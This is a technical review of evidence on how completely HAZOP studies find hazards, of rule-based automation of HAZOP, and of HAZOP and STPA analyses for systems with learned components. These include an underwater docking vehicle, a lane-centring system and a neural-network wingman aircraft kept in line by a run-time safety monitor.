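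Comparisons with accidents can make HAZOP look better or worse than it is. Someone who already knows that a fitter left a valve closed will easily believe that a team would have thought of it, so Suokas and Pyy's judgements may be too generous. But when a team finds a hazard, the company usually acts on it, which makes the accident less likely. Accident records therefore contain a disproportionate number of hazards that teams missed, so comparisons with them underrate the method.

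The second problem is more serious in the American data MacGregor cites. A 2009 paper reviewed 21 major incidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board, in which 39 people died and 282 were injured. The most frequent contributing failure was a hazard analysis that missed a credible cause. The review shows that such omissions can kill people, but not how common they are, because it leaves out plants whose analyses prevented an accident.

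### Estimating the hazards nobody found

Researchers would need a full list of a plant's hazards to know what share a HAZOP team found, but teams do these studies because no such list exists. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

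Caseley and colleagues applied this to two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. The equipment was for a land vehicle, not a process plant, but both contractors used HAZOP along with checklists and their experience of similar projects. If the contractors list N₁ and N₂ hazards and have N₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

| | Halfway through the assessment | At the end |
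|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had found 85 to 88% of the estimated total. The formula implies that together they had missed 11 or 12 hazards halfway through and about one by the end. Some hazards that only one contractor listed were ordinary. One contractor missed excessive vibration, and the other missed inadequate ventilation.

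The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, as Caseley and colleagues acknowledge. Two teams that use the same method, standard and user requirements are likely to overlook the same things. If there were ten more hazards of a kind that HAZOP never identifies, neither team would list them, and the estimate would still be 46.9. The result is better evidence that the teams agreed than that they were right. Even so, they disagreed about how severe the consequences would be for 12 of the 35 shared hazards, although differences between the two designs explained most of the larger gaps.

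### A rival method

MacGregor compared three real HAZOP studies from the oil and gas industry with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), a method he promotes. In PFFM, an engineer prepares a list of causes before the meeting by following the flow through the drawings and assuming that each component fails in turn. The HAZOP studies listed 822 causes, about half of the 1,682 listed using PFFM.

That 49% compares only the lengths of the two lists, and a list can be longer because it divides causes more finely, which is also why HAZOP scored 115% on one node. The comparison is better for the largest case, a refinery unit called a delayed coker, because MacGregor matched the two lists item by item. Of PFFM's 1,470 causes, 1,024 had no counterpart in the HAZOP study, and 95 of HAZOP's causes had none in PFFM.

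Several causes can also lead to the same hazard. Ten different valves might cause the same overpressure, and missing one of them matters little if a relief valve protects the vessel. MacGregor estimates that a tenth of the missed causes could release hazardous material, and that a tenth of those lack adequate safeguards. By this guess, about ten of the 1,024 missed causes could release hot oil without adequate safeguards, which would still justify the review.

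MacGregor has an interest in the outcome. For two of the three sites, he compared the work of a full HAZOP team with a PFFM list prepared from drawings alone. That should have put PFFM at a disadvantage, and it did in one respect, because the HAZOP teams knew about forest fires, hail and awkward maintenance tasks that do not appear on any drawing. But some of the HAZOP teams' omissions are hard to excuse whichever method is better. For example, two of the three HAZOP studies never considered a fire around the equipment.

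### Losses and safeguards

Stevens and Humphreys, in *Calibrating HAZOP Studies*, compared losses estimated from HAZOP studies with recorded losses. From several studies of storage sites for fuels and chemicals, they compiled 15 general events, such as an overfilled tank or a spill from a loading arm. They assigned each risk at one facility a frequency range and a cost range, then simulated many years of operation. The simulated losses averaged $53.9 million a year. Records of 52 large losses since 1958 gave $48.1 million a year for the industry worldwide. They consider the two figures close enough to give confidence in the HAZOP study and the estimates.

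The agreement does little to show whether the studies missed any hazards. The published frequencies for overfilling a tank range from 2.7 in a million to one in a thousand per year, a factor of 370. If the studies had overlooked an event that costs $5 million a year, slightly high estimates for the other events would have hidden the gap. Stevens and Humphreys also report that accident records contain examples of every event on their list. This confirms that the listed hazards are real, but a test of completeness would have to check whether every recorded loss matches an item on the list.

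*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOP studies of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those shown on the piping and instrumentation diagrams. The diagrams provided the total needed to measure completeness. The safeguards were ordinary control systems, alarms that require an operator to act, automatic safety functions, and mechanical devices such as relief valves. Completeness varied significantly with the leader's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method, and it tended to improve when companies repeated a study later.

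This is a practical measure of quality, because an auditor can count relief valves. But a safeguard exists because a designer already thought of the hazard, so a team could list every safeguard on the drawings and still miss the hazards a HAZOP most needs to find, those for which nobody installed one.

| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suokas and Pyy | Factors behind 69 incidents | 55% identified, for four methods |
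| Suokas's results for HAZOP, in Caseley and colleagues | Hazards in accident reports | 71% identified |
| Caseley and colleagues | An estimated total from two teams | 85–88% found by each team |
| MacGregor | Causes listed by a rival method | 49% as many causes |
| Stevens and Humphreys | Recorded financial losses | Simulated losses 12% higher; no share of hazards |
| Indonesian study | Safeguards on the drawings | Varied with the leader's experience and consistency |

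The percentages are shares of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. None is a share of all the hazards in a plant. Together, they show at most that competent teams often miss a substantial part of what another source reveals, and miss more when the problem involves people than when it involves equipment.

### Faulty method or faulty practice

Critics and practitioners disagree about why HAZOP misses hazards. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarizes a 2015 critique by Paul Baybutt, who blames much of the problem on the method. He argues that the guide words have limits, that there is little guidance on how to identify causes, and that teams have difficulty with several deviations at once. He finds it counterintuitive to start from a deviation and reason back to its causes and forward to its consequences. He also warns that HAZOP's orderly structure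 gives a deceptive sense of security.

Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that nobody can guarantee a team has reviewed every possibility. They also write that HAZOP represents human error and organizational failure poorly, which fits the low figures of Suokas and Pyy. They cite Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents can result from faulty interactions between components that each work correctly. A search for deviations can miss such accidents because nothing in any single node has deviated.

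In *HAZOP failure*, Colin Feltoe (2013) draws on his experience as a HAZOP leader in New Zealand and blames such failures mainly on poor preparation and management. He lists problems such as untrained leaders, inaccurate drawings, tired teams, and design engineers who answer every question with "that can't happen". He considers both too little time and the lack of a proper design review beforehand to be common. Without that review, the team spends its sessions working out whether the plant will function at all. Project managers often tell the leader how long the study will take before anyone has counted the nodes. Full studies take long enough to leave plenty of room for cuts. Wu and Lind estimate five or six hours per drawing for new equipment on an existing site, and six to eight weeks for a major new refinery unit.

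The documented accidents mostly support Feltoe. Wu and Lind reproduce a list of 17 ways in which a HAZOP study can go wrong, with examples from US accident investigations. Four are constraints, such as too small a budget, and the other 13 are errors or omissions by the people involved:

- Before a release of oleum, a corrosive form of sulphuric acid, the team worked from a drawing that left out an emergency power supply. It could have examined every deviation on that drawing without finding the hazard.
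- The analysis for BP's Texas City refinery did not consider start-up and shutdown.
- At Formosa Plastics, the team left out guide words that matter for processes run in batches.
- At Sterigenics, nobody examined what would happen if a gas reached an explosive concentration.

The list also has an entry for inherent limits of the method, but gives no example. The lack of an example is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigator can nearly always find something the team should have done. MacGregor remarks that people rarely blame the method itself.

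The practitioners' strongest point is perhaps that HAZOP studies are scoped too narrowly. At the delayed coker, the HAZOP study had left out equipment such as steam turbines and chemical injection units. When the PFFM team reviewed this equipment, it listed 425 causes and made 29 recommendations. Better guide words would not have helped, because the HAZOP team had not applied any to this equipment. Rushton and colleagues likewise judged some offshore companies' procedures deficient because they gave too little attention to start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal running.

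But better practice can't fix everything. No schedule has room for 979,300 pairs. At T2 Laboratories, another case on the list, people did not understand the dangers of the chemical reaction, and even a well-rested team with accurate drawings could have missed them. If a method works only with experienced people, complete information and weeks of uninterrupted time, anyone relying on it needs to know how it performs under ordinary conditions. Feltoe himself writes that teams can approach the ideal of identifying all hazards only "asymptotically".

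### Automating HAZOP with rules

A computer can examine all 1,400 deviations in minutes without tiring, so from the late 1980s several groups tried to automate HAZOP with hand-written rules. One of the best-documented programs is AutoHAZID, developed at Loughborough University in England with help from VTT. *Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification* (Heino, 1999) describes the program and tests its results.

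The program has a library of models for pumps, valves, tanks and other equipment, and it connects these models according to the plant's drawings. The result is a network of variables joined by arrows with a plus or minus sign. For the cooling-water line, part of the network would be:

pump speed → (+) water flow → (−) reactor temperature → (+) reactor pressure

To examine LESS flow, the program follows the arrows forward to a higher temperature and a higher pressure, and backward to a slow pump. It searches every path in the network, so it achieves relative completeness automatically.

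The signs don't include quantities, which leads to many false alarms. Heino gives the example of a heat exchanger that loses its cooling water. The program reports that the exchanger may overheat, but this is usually not a problem because designers normally build exchangers to withstand the temperature of the incoming process fluid. Heino added knowledge about fluids so that the program can, for instance, reject "blockage by frozen fluid" as a cause if a liquid is nowhere near its freezing point. In a test on a simple separator, this reduced the number of causes from 37 to 26 and consequences from 29 to 13, and Heino judged the rejections correct.

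Process safety experts then compared AutoHAZID with human teams on five sections of real plants. They counted scenarios, meaning a cause together with its consequence:

| Plant section | Team's scenarios that the program also found | Program's scenarios that were correct | Program's scenarios that were correct and of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 36% | 49% | 10% |
| Trichloroethane storage | 33% | 33% | 29% |
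| Propane rectification | 60% | 69% | 24% |
| Benzene storage | 50% | 83% | 27% |
| Separation | 53% | 53% | Not available |

The benzene figures are unreliable because the program and the team had worked from different descriptions of the plant. Heino considers the results in the first column reasonable, since potential vendors had estimated that a tool would be worth selling if it found 25% of a team's scenarios. The results in the last column are the bigger obstacle to using the program, because an engineer would have had to read ten scenarios in the absorption section to find one worth discussing.

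The first column also shows that an analysis can have relative completeness and still miss many hazards. The program examined its whole network but missed 40 to 67% of the scenarios people found, because those scenarios depended on facts that were not in its models. Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present at the beginning of HAZOP, was impressed by a program that Purdue University researchers developed in the mid-1990s. But he warned, according to Pasman and Rogers, that a serious hazard may depend on something the drawings do not show and only one person in the room knows.

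Later programs added simulations of the process or searched records of earlier studies. One program for pharmaceutical plants cut the time a study takes by about half, and another drew on more than 900 cases from the Chinese petrochemical industry. Some developers claim much better results than AutoHAZID's, but Pasman and Rogers note that nobody has tested the programs against one another on the same plants.

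## HAZOP applied to an underwater vehicle with learned components

A HAZOP team asks what happens when part of a system deviates from its specified behavior, such as when a pipe carries less water than it should, but no one specifies what each part of a trained network should do. As early as 2006, specialists in neural network software complained that they had no guidance on risk assessment for such networks, and that general methods for software did not always apply.

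In 2022, Qi, Conmy and colleagues proposed HILLS, a version of HAZOP for machines with learned components, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. To their knowledge, it was the first to account for the characteristics of machine learning. They tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and park in it. The vehicle comes from the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022.

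The vehicle's camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object-detection network. The vehicle then locates the objects and plans a path. In the full project, it also has a motion planner trained by reinforcement learning, which is the part closest to a learned controller. Qi and colleagues left this planner out for lack of space, so their published analysis covers only perception.

### Three levels

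HILLS divides the system into three levels, and the team applies guide words to each level separately.

| Level | What the team examines | Nodes for the vehicle | Some deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The machine and the data passing through it | User, hardware, data transmission | No action, part of action, wrong value |
| ML lifecycle | How people prepare the data, then train and install the network | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings, deployment, localisation | Wrong label, wrong setting, no localisation |
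| Inner ML | The structure of the network | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction, imprecise extraction |

As in an ordinary HAZOP, a deviation combines a guide word with an attribute, such as "no" with "action". Qi and colleagues keep some of the usual guide words but change their meaning. "More" and "less" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means that a definition or setting is incomplete. They also add five words: "wrong", "invalid" (a value that may conflict with other components), "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (some of the data cannot be labelled).

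Here is one row from each level, reworded:

| Level and node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: data from camera to classifier | No action | The vehicle follows an erratic trajectory | The camera briefly sends no data | Add a guidance system that uses sound |
| ML lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label | The network is inaccurate | Someone labels images incorrectly | Keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X |
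| Inner ML: feature extraction | Wrong extraction | The network loses information from the image | A pooling layer, which shrinks the image data, has unsuitable settings | Choose a different type of pooling |

Qi and colleagues call the results at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because an inaccurate network cannot hurt anyone until a machine acts on its output. The team starts at the system level and can stop before reaching the inside of the network if it has already found and mitigated every hazard. This order makes sense because a second guidance system helps no matter why the detector fails.

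HILLS is meant to cover all potential hazards, but it would be hard to check even its relative completeness. Qi and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to the experts, and their tables contain deviations such as "attacked" and "imprecise extracting", whose guide words they do not define.

### Guide words for a trained network

YOLO's closest thing to a design intent is to find the dock, and nobody can break this down into an intent for each weight. HILLS avoids this problem by examining the people who built the network. Someone labelling images intends to mark every dock as a dock, so "wrong label" is as clear a deviation as LESS flow in a water pipe. But a network can miss the dock even if everyone who worked on it did their job correctly. Qi and colleagues accept this, so they also look inside the network.

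Dividing a network into nodes is also difficult, because its layers do not have separate jobs as a pump and a valve do. If a network has at most five layers, HILLS treats each layer as a node. For a larger network like YOLO, it groups the layers into blocks with a broad function, such as feature extraction. The team can then apply guide words to these nodes, but it is hard to say what the resulting deviations would look like. Nobody can tell whether a block has extracted the wrong features, because there is no list of the right ones. The causes in this part of the analysis mostly restate general advice on training networks, such as avoiding too few layers or too high a learning rate, and would apply to almost any image network, on land or under water.

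Networks also fail without anything being broken. In a plant, a deviation usually begins with an event, such as a pump stopping. When a trained network misses the dock, it is computing the same function as the day before on a different image. HILLS covers one such case, in which an attacker perturbs the input, and it attributes some errors to gaps in the training data. But none of its guide words would prompt a team to ask about silt in the water, glare from a lamp or a dock seen from behind. An experienced team might think of these anyway, and one of the listed mitigations is a camera that is robust to its environment. For a verifier, this is the most serious omission in HILLS, because no step has the team describe the inputs that a precondition should cover.

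### Links between the levels

After filling in a table for each level, the team has to work out which deviations cause which. Qi and colleagues suggest using the guide words as clues. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level and "no action" at the system level both contain "no", so the team should ask whether they are connected. They probably are, since a vehicle that doesn't know where it is may do nothing while a current carries it off course. The team should also consider guide words with related meanings, such as "no" and "part of".

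A shared guide word can also mislead. "Wrong label" has the same guide word as "wrong value" at the system level, where the hazard is loss of communication, but mislabelled photographs do not cut off communication. They are more likely to make the detector miss an obstacle, so that the vehicle takes no action to avoid it. The team would not find that link by matching words, because the cause is labelled "wrong" and the effect "no". Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose guide words subjectively and that their rule works only when the words are identical.

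They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each threat, cause or mitigation has a probability that depends on the others connected to it, which a team could use to estimate how much a mitigation helps. They describe practical use as an open challenge. The probabilities in their example are only illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experts.

Their only evaluation is the case study. It produced guide words, causes and mitigations that an ordinary HAZOP might not have, but they did not do an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle for comparison. They also did not compare their list with a second team's or with accidents, as researchers have done for process plants. They did not prove any property of the vehicle or its network.

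### From an erratic trajectory to a property

An erratic trajectory can take the vehicle into an unsafe area. One mitigation is to keep a safe distance if the vehicle is uncertain. An engineer could try to turn this into a property of the motion planner that the published analysis left out.

Suppose the planner receives three numbers: the detector's confidence p in its identification of an object, the distance d to the object, and the speed v at which the vehicle is approaching it. It returns a speed through the water, which is positive towards the object and negative away from it. With letters for the unknown numbers, the property is:

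for all p from 0 to p₀, all v from 0 to V and all d from 0 to D + v²/(2a) + vt, the commanded speed is at most −c.

The analysis supplies none of the six numbers that a verifier would need:

| Missing number | Meaning | How an engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Confidence below which the vehicle counts as uncertain | Measure how often the detector is wrong at each level of confidence |
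| V | Highest approach speed | Add the strongest current to the vehicle's top speed |
| D | Safe distance | Consider the vehicle's size and the error in its position |
| a | Rate at which the thrusters can slow the vehicle | Test the vehicle in water |
| t | Delay before the thrusters respond | Measure it |
| c | Speed of the strongest current towards the object | Survey the site |

For example, a vehicle approaching at 1.5 m/s, with a = 0.25 m/s², t = 0.5 s and D = 1 m, has to start reversing when the object is 1 + 4.5 + 0.75 = 6.25 m away.

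The HAZOP did contribute to the postcondition. A car that brakes to a stop usually stays where it is, but an underwater vehicle that stops its thrusters drifts with the current. Qi and colleagues mention this drift when explaining why "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory. An engineer who adapted the braking car's property without reading their analysis might have required a commanded speed of zero. A verifier could then have proved that property, even though it lets the vehicle drift into the object.

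The property still has a gap, because a detector trained on mislabelled images can be confident and wrong. If it mistakes an obstacle for the dock with a confidence above p₀, the property does not apply and the planner may steer at the obstacle. For mislabelling, Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X, but they do not give a value for X. Even if they did, the requirement would be on how often the classifier is right, which does not fit the form of a precondition and postcondition.

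### A failure rate instead of a proof

Other work from the same project explains how to choose such a number. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine HAZOP with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a failure of the whole system:

1. The team lists the safety properties that the vehicle should have and uses HAZOP to study deviations from them. If a mitigation adds a new safety property, the team repeats this step.
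2. It arranges the causes and consequences into chains of events.
3. It joins the chains into a fault tree, with a violated safety property at the top and failures such as a misclassification at the bottom.
4. It decides how likely a violation may be and works down the tree to a limit for each component.

Suppose a collision happens only if the detector misidentifies an object and the acoustic system also misses it, and that the two failures are independent. If the acoustic system misses one object in 100, and the operator accepts one collision per 100,000 encounters, the detector may misidentify at most one object in 1,000. The operator still has to justify the accepted collision rate. Dong and colleagues list principles from other industries, such as a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but they find no accepted practice for systems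 with learned components.

The quantity they then estimate for the classifier is

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets image x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next image. They estimate it from the classifier's behaviour in small regions around sample images, weighted by how often the vehicle is likely to encounter such images. Within each region they want to know the proportion of errors. They agree with earlier researchers that a yes-or-no verdict on the worst case is neither necessary nor realistically achievable. They also count an answer as correct only if it matches the true label, which robustness alone does not require.

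This approach suits a camera network because nobody can define the set of all images of a dock. But an average can hide a dangerous condition. If one image in 2,000 shows silty water and the detector fails on every such image, λ is 0.0005, within a limit of 0.001. But on a silty day, the detector fails every time. The definition of λ treats successive images as independent, which they would not be on such a day.

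### Lane centring in cars

In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guidance page from the University of York, Hawkins names HAZOP and STPA as the two most common hazard analysis methods for automated driving. He finds little guidance on how to interpret guide words in this field. He cites one set, from work by Bagschik and colleagues on an unmanned protective vehicle, that has separate guide words for each kind of activity. For perception they are "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". A team can apply these to a component's output whether the component was trained or written by hand.

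Hawkins's detailed example is a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) listed 24 functions of a generic system that keeps a car in its lane, and applied seven guide words to each. The 168 combinations gave 153 malfunctions, because some gave none and others gave more than one. They judged that 113 of these malfunctions could lead to at least one of five hazards, such as the car leaving its lane because the system steers too much.

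One function is to calculate the steering torque needed to return the car to its path. The first two columns below paraphrase part of the study, and the third shows how an engineer might turn each malfunction into a property of a learned steering controller.

| Guide word | Malfunction | Possible property |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect direction | The torque has the right size but the wrong direction | If the car is more than e metres left of its path and not already heading back, the torque is not to the left |
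| Not requested | The system calculates a torque when the car is already on its path | If the car is within e metres of a straight path and parallel to it, the torque is at most m |
| More than intended | The torque is higher than necessary | The torque never exceeds a fixed limit |

These are much closer to properties a verifier can check than the rows for the underwater vehicle are. Becker and colleagues even mention a possible limit of 3 newton-metres, low enough for the driver to override the system. The difference is mainly that they applied the guide words to a function with a stated purpose and a numerical output. A HILLS team could do the same with the motion planner's output and would probably learn more than by asking what "wrong extraction" means.

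The figure of 113 comes from a list that Becker and colleagues describe as not exhaustive and dependent on the analyst's judgement. The list includes six malfunctions of the driver alert, a function they place outside the scope of the hazard analysis. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) treats failure to deactivate at the driver's request as hazardous, but not being "stuck in activated mode", although a driver would struggle to tell the two apart.

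Becker and colleagues also consider only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. They exclude perception failures and poor lighting, although a trained lane detector could easily miss a marking in low sun while all its electronics were working. NHTSA later published a separate report, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020). "Safety of the intended functionality" is the industry's term for safety when nothing has malfunctioned.

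The 113 malfunctions did not lead directly to safety requirements either. Becker and colleagues used the HAZOP to identify the five hazards and rated the risk of each. They then derived 73 requirements using STPA and an analysis of failure modes, and carried the risk ratings over to them. An engineer could therefore use the study's records to trace a property back to a hazard, but not through the HAZOP table.

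### Studies since 2025

More recent HAZOP studies of learned controllers are hard to find. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies guide words to the control system of a dam's spillway gates, including its sensor readings and commands, but the controller is conventional. *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), a standard on risk and reliability from the International Organization for Standardization, covers sensors, communication devices and other parts that affect the vehicle's "digital mission". These could include a trained detector, though the standard's scope does not mention one. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyzes systems with learned components, but it uses STPA instead of HAZOP, with large language models helping to work through the checklist of unsafe control actions.

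## STPA applied to a neural network that flies in formation

STPA examines the commands that pass between the parts of a system, so a team can treat a whole neural network as one controller without specifying what each layer should do. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) used STPA to plan a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash before anyone had built the system. In the test, a human pilot flies the lead aircraft along a planned path. A network trained by reinforcement learning flies a second aircraft, the wingman, which starts some distance away and moves into formation with the lead.

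A separate monitor checks each command the network sends to the wingman and changes any that would be unsafe, an arrangement called run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues believe theirs was the first STPA of a neural network controller with such a monitor. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or a Learjet, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

### The four steps

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner summarize the method in four steps:

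1. List the losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, look for contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and add safeguards or requirements.

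Hobbs and colleagues use four types of unsafe control action, and they apply them to feedback as well as to commands:

| Type | Example from the flight test |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | The network commands a manoeuvre that takes the wingman too close to the lead |
| Not given when needed | A fault stops the network from sending any command |
| Given too early or too late | The network's clock drifts out of step with the monitor's |
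| Too long or too short | The lead pilot's radio warning is too brief for the wingman's pilot to act on |

An unsafe control action also includes the context in which the command is unsafe. STPA therefore seems well suited to a verifier, since the context could become a precondition and the ban on the command a postcondition.

### Losses, hazards and control structure

The analysis starts from five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. Hobbs and colleagues link these losses to six hazards.

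| Hazard | Losses it could lead to |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is too close to another aircraft or to terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | The same three, plus the consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively for its pilot or structure | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
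| The aircraft loses test data before anyone can copy it | Mission failure |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned test | Mission failure |

The hazards on this list came from outside STPA. Three came from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, and one came from a rule that an automatic ground-avoidance system must not injure the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues added the last two. If they had missed a hazard, the later steps could have missed every command that leads to it. They also interviewed people involved in such tests and listed 14 scenarios in advance, including icing, loss of GPS and flight through the lead aircraft's jet wash.

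The control structure has nine links between the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft, plus 17 signals inside the wingman. The network's commands take this route:

network → monitor → control selector → airframe

The monitor prevents collisions with the lead and keeps the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A second safeguard, the envelope protection monitor, checks quantities such as roll angle and airframe load, and makes the selector switch to the safety pilot's commands if one exceeds its limit. The pilot backs up both systems and watches for dangers that neither covers.

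The analysis changed the design by showing that it needed six more signals, including some that let the crew adjust the monitor and see the network's status. It also showed that someone has to check the wingman's position before the network takes over, because a wingman that starts too close to the lead or to the boundary may have no safe maneuver. A verifier would also need these limits on the starting position, as the precondition of a closed-loop property.

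### 69 unsafe control actions

Hobbs and colleagues give no totals, but their tables contain 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Of these, 42 actions and 42 requirements concern the messages from the lead to the wingman. Only four actions and five requirements concern the network's commands to the monitor.

So many of the requirements concern messages from the lead because the team examined each item in the lead's position report separately, including speed, acceleration and remaining fuel. Much of the resulting text follows a template. Under the fuel requirement, for example, the lead must report a faulty reading as an "invalid orientation rate", a phrase left over from another row.

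The tables, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as work in progress, cover seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman and one of the nine links outside it. STPA's test of relative completeness is whether the team considered all four types for every signal, and the published tables do not yet pass it. Even the network's commands have no entry for wrong duration. That type may not apply to a command that the network renews many times a second, but nobody recorded a decision to leave it out.

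### From an unsafe command to a formula

One of the network's four unsafe control actions is to give the monitor a command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead. The chain from loss to requirement is:

- **Loss:** people die or an aircraft is destroyed.
- **Hazard:** the wingman violates its minimum separation.
- **Unsafe control action:** the network gives a command that would cause this.
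- **Scenario:** its training did not take safety constraints into account.
- **Safety requirement:** if the network's command would violate safe separation, the monitor shall correct it.

Let E, N and U be positions to the east, to the north and upwards, with the subscripts W for the wingman and L for the lead. If ρ is the minimum separation, the requirement becomes a closed-loop property:

G [√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ ≥ 0]

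The formula covers only part of the hazard, which also includes terrain and other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues deal with terrain by setting a minimum altitude, and with other traffic by having the safety pilot take over. An operator enters the value of ρ, so a further requirement is to check that value.

The monitor cannot wait until the separation is down to ρ, because a wingman that is still closing fast at that distance has no time to stop. It needs a margin that depends on speed. Suppose the wingman is directly behind the lead, which flies at constant speed. The wingman is d feet away, closes at c ft/s and can slow down by at most 10 ft/s². If ρ is 100 ft, the margin is

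h = d − 100 − c²/20,

where c²/20 is a stopping distance, as in the braking car's property. The wingman can still avoid violating the separation as long as h ≥ 0.

The monitor protects this margin by limiting how fast it can shrink. Say that h may fall by at most 0.5h per second, so that it falls more slowly as it approaches zero. If u is the commanded change in closing speed per second, h changes at the rate −c − cu/10, and the limit becomes

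cu ≤ 5h − 10c.

At a closing speed of 20 ft/s, this gives:

| Distance d | Margin h | Largest permitted u |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ft | 80 ft | +10 ft/s² |
| 140 ft | 20 ft | −5 ft/s² |
| 120 ft | 0 ft | −10 ft/s² |

If the network commands u = 0 at 200 ft, the monitor passes the command on. At 140 ft, it replaces the same command with −5, the nearest permitted value. Hobbs and colleagues propose a general version of this monitor, which replaces the network's command with the closest one that satisfies every constraint. They expect it to interfere less with the flight than a monitor that switches to a preset escape manoeuvre.

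### What remains for a network verifier

As long as the monitor works, any network satisfies the separation formula, even an untrained one, so the proof that matters is about the monitor, its sensors and its timing. To address the network's unsafe command itself, Hobbs and colleagues require engineers to train the network either with penalties for breaking certain constraints or with the monitor running. An auditor could confirm that this was done, but a network verifier could not, because the requirement doesn't specify the network's outputs. A network trained this way could still give an unsafe command.

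The table below sorts the 44 requirements for the wingman's internal signals by who or what has to meet them. The sorting is an editorial judgement. A requirement that names several parts counts once, under the network if the network is one of them.

| Falls on | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 9 | Training teaches it to stay within the flight limits despite noise |
| Monitor | 12 | It computes a safe command within the time available |
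| Selector, envelope protection and other equipment | 16 | The selector switches to the safety pilot if the monitor sends nothing |
| Safety pilot | 7 | The pilot watches for flight paths into the lead's jet wash |

The other 42 requirements, on the lead's messages, mostly call for sensor checks, contingency plans and briefings. None of them names the network.

Of the nine requirements on the network, three concern training, two concern faults, two concern clocks, one concerns data recording, and one concerns tolerance of noisy or missing readings. The last could become a robustness property if someone replaced its "reasonable amount of noise" with a measured sensor error. Two of the training requirements, which have identical wording, might yield a limit on the roll angle that the network may command. A network verifier could therefore check at most three of the 86 requirements, and all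 three still need numbers.

Engineers could verify a more useful property, which Hobbs and colleagues do not ask for, by requiring the network's own output u to satisfy cu ≤ 5h − 10c in every state with h ≥ 0. Within the simple model, the monitor would then never have to correct the network to preserve separation. A proof of this property would matter most when the monitor is off, and the crew can switch it off in flight.

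The strongest candidates for verification may be four conditions that Hobbs and colleagues call soft safety constraints. For example, when the two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should fly no higher than the lead. They wrote formulas for three of the four and use the constraints to train the network, but the monitor does not enforce them, so only the pilot can step in if the network violates one. Proving them would require a closed-loop analysis because they concern the positions of the aircraft rather than a single network command.

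Leaving so little to the network is deliberate, and sensible for a first flight. It resembles Nora Ammann's suggestion to keep an advanced controller within reach of a simple backup. It also means most of the dangers lie outside the network. For example, one requirement concerns a monitor that sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. A command of 500 ft/s would then become 500 knots, or 844 ft/s, and no proof about the network would reveal the mistake.

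### A survey of 31 studies

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed how other researchers had applied STPA to systems that may contain learned components. Some of the same group developed HILLS for the underwater vehicle. The review covers 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023, selected from 144 found by searching titles and abstracts. Road vehicles were the most common subject, but the papers also cover ships, drones, an automatic crane and a smart television.

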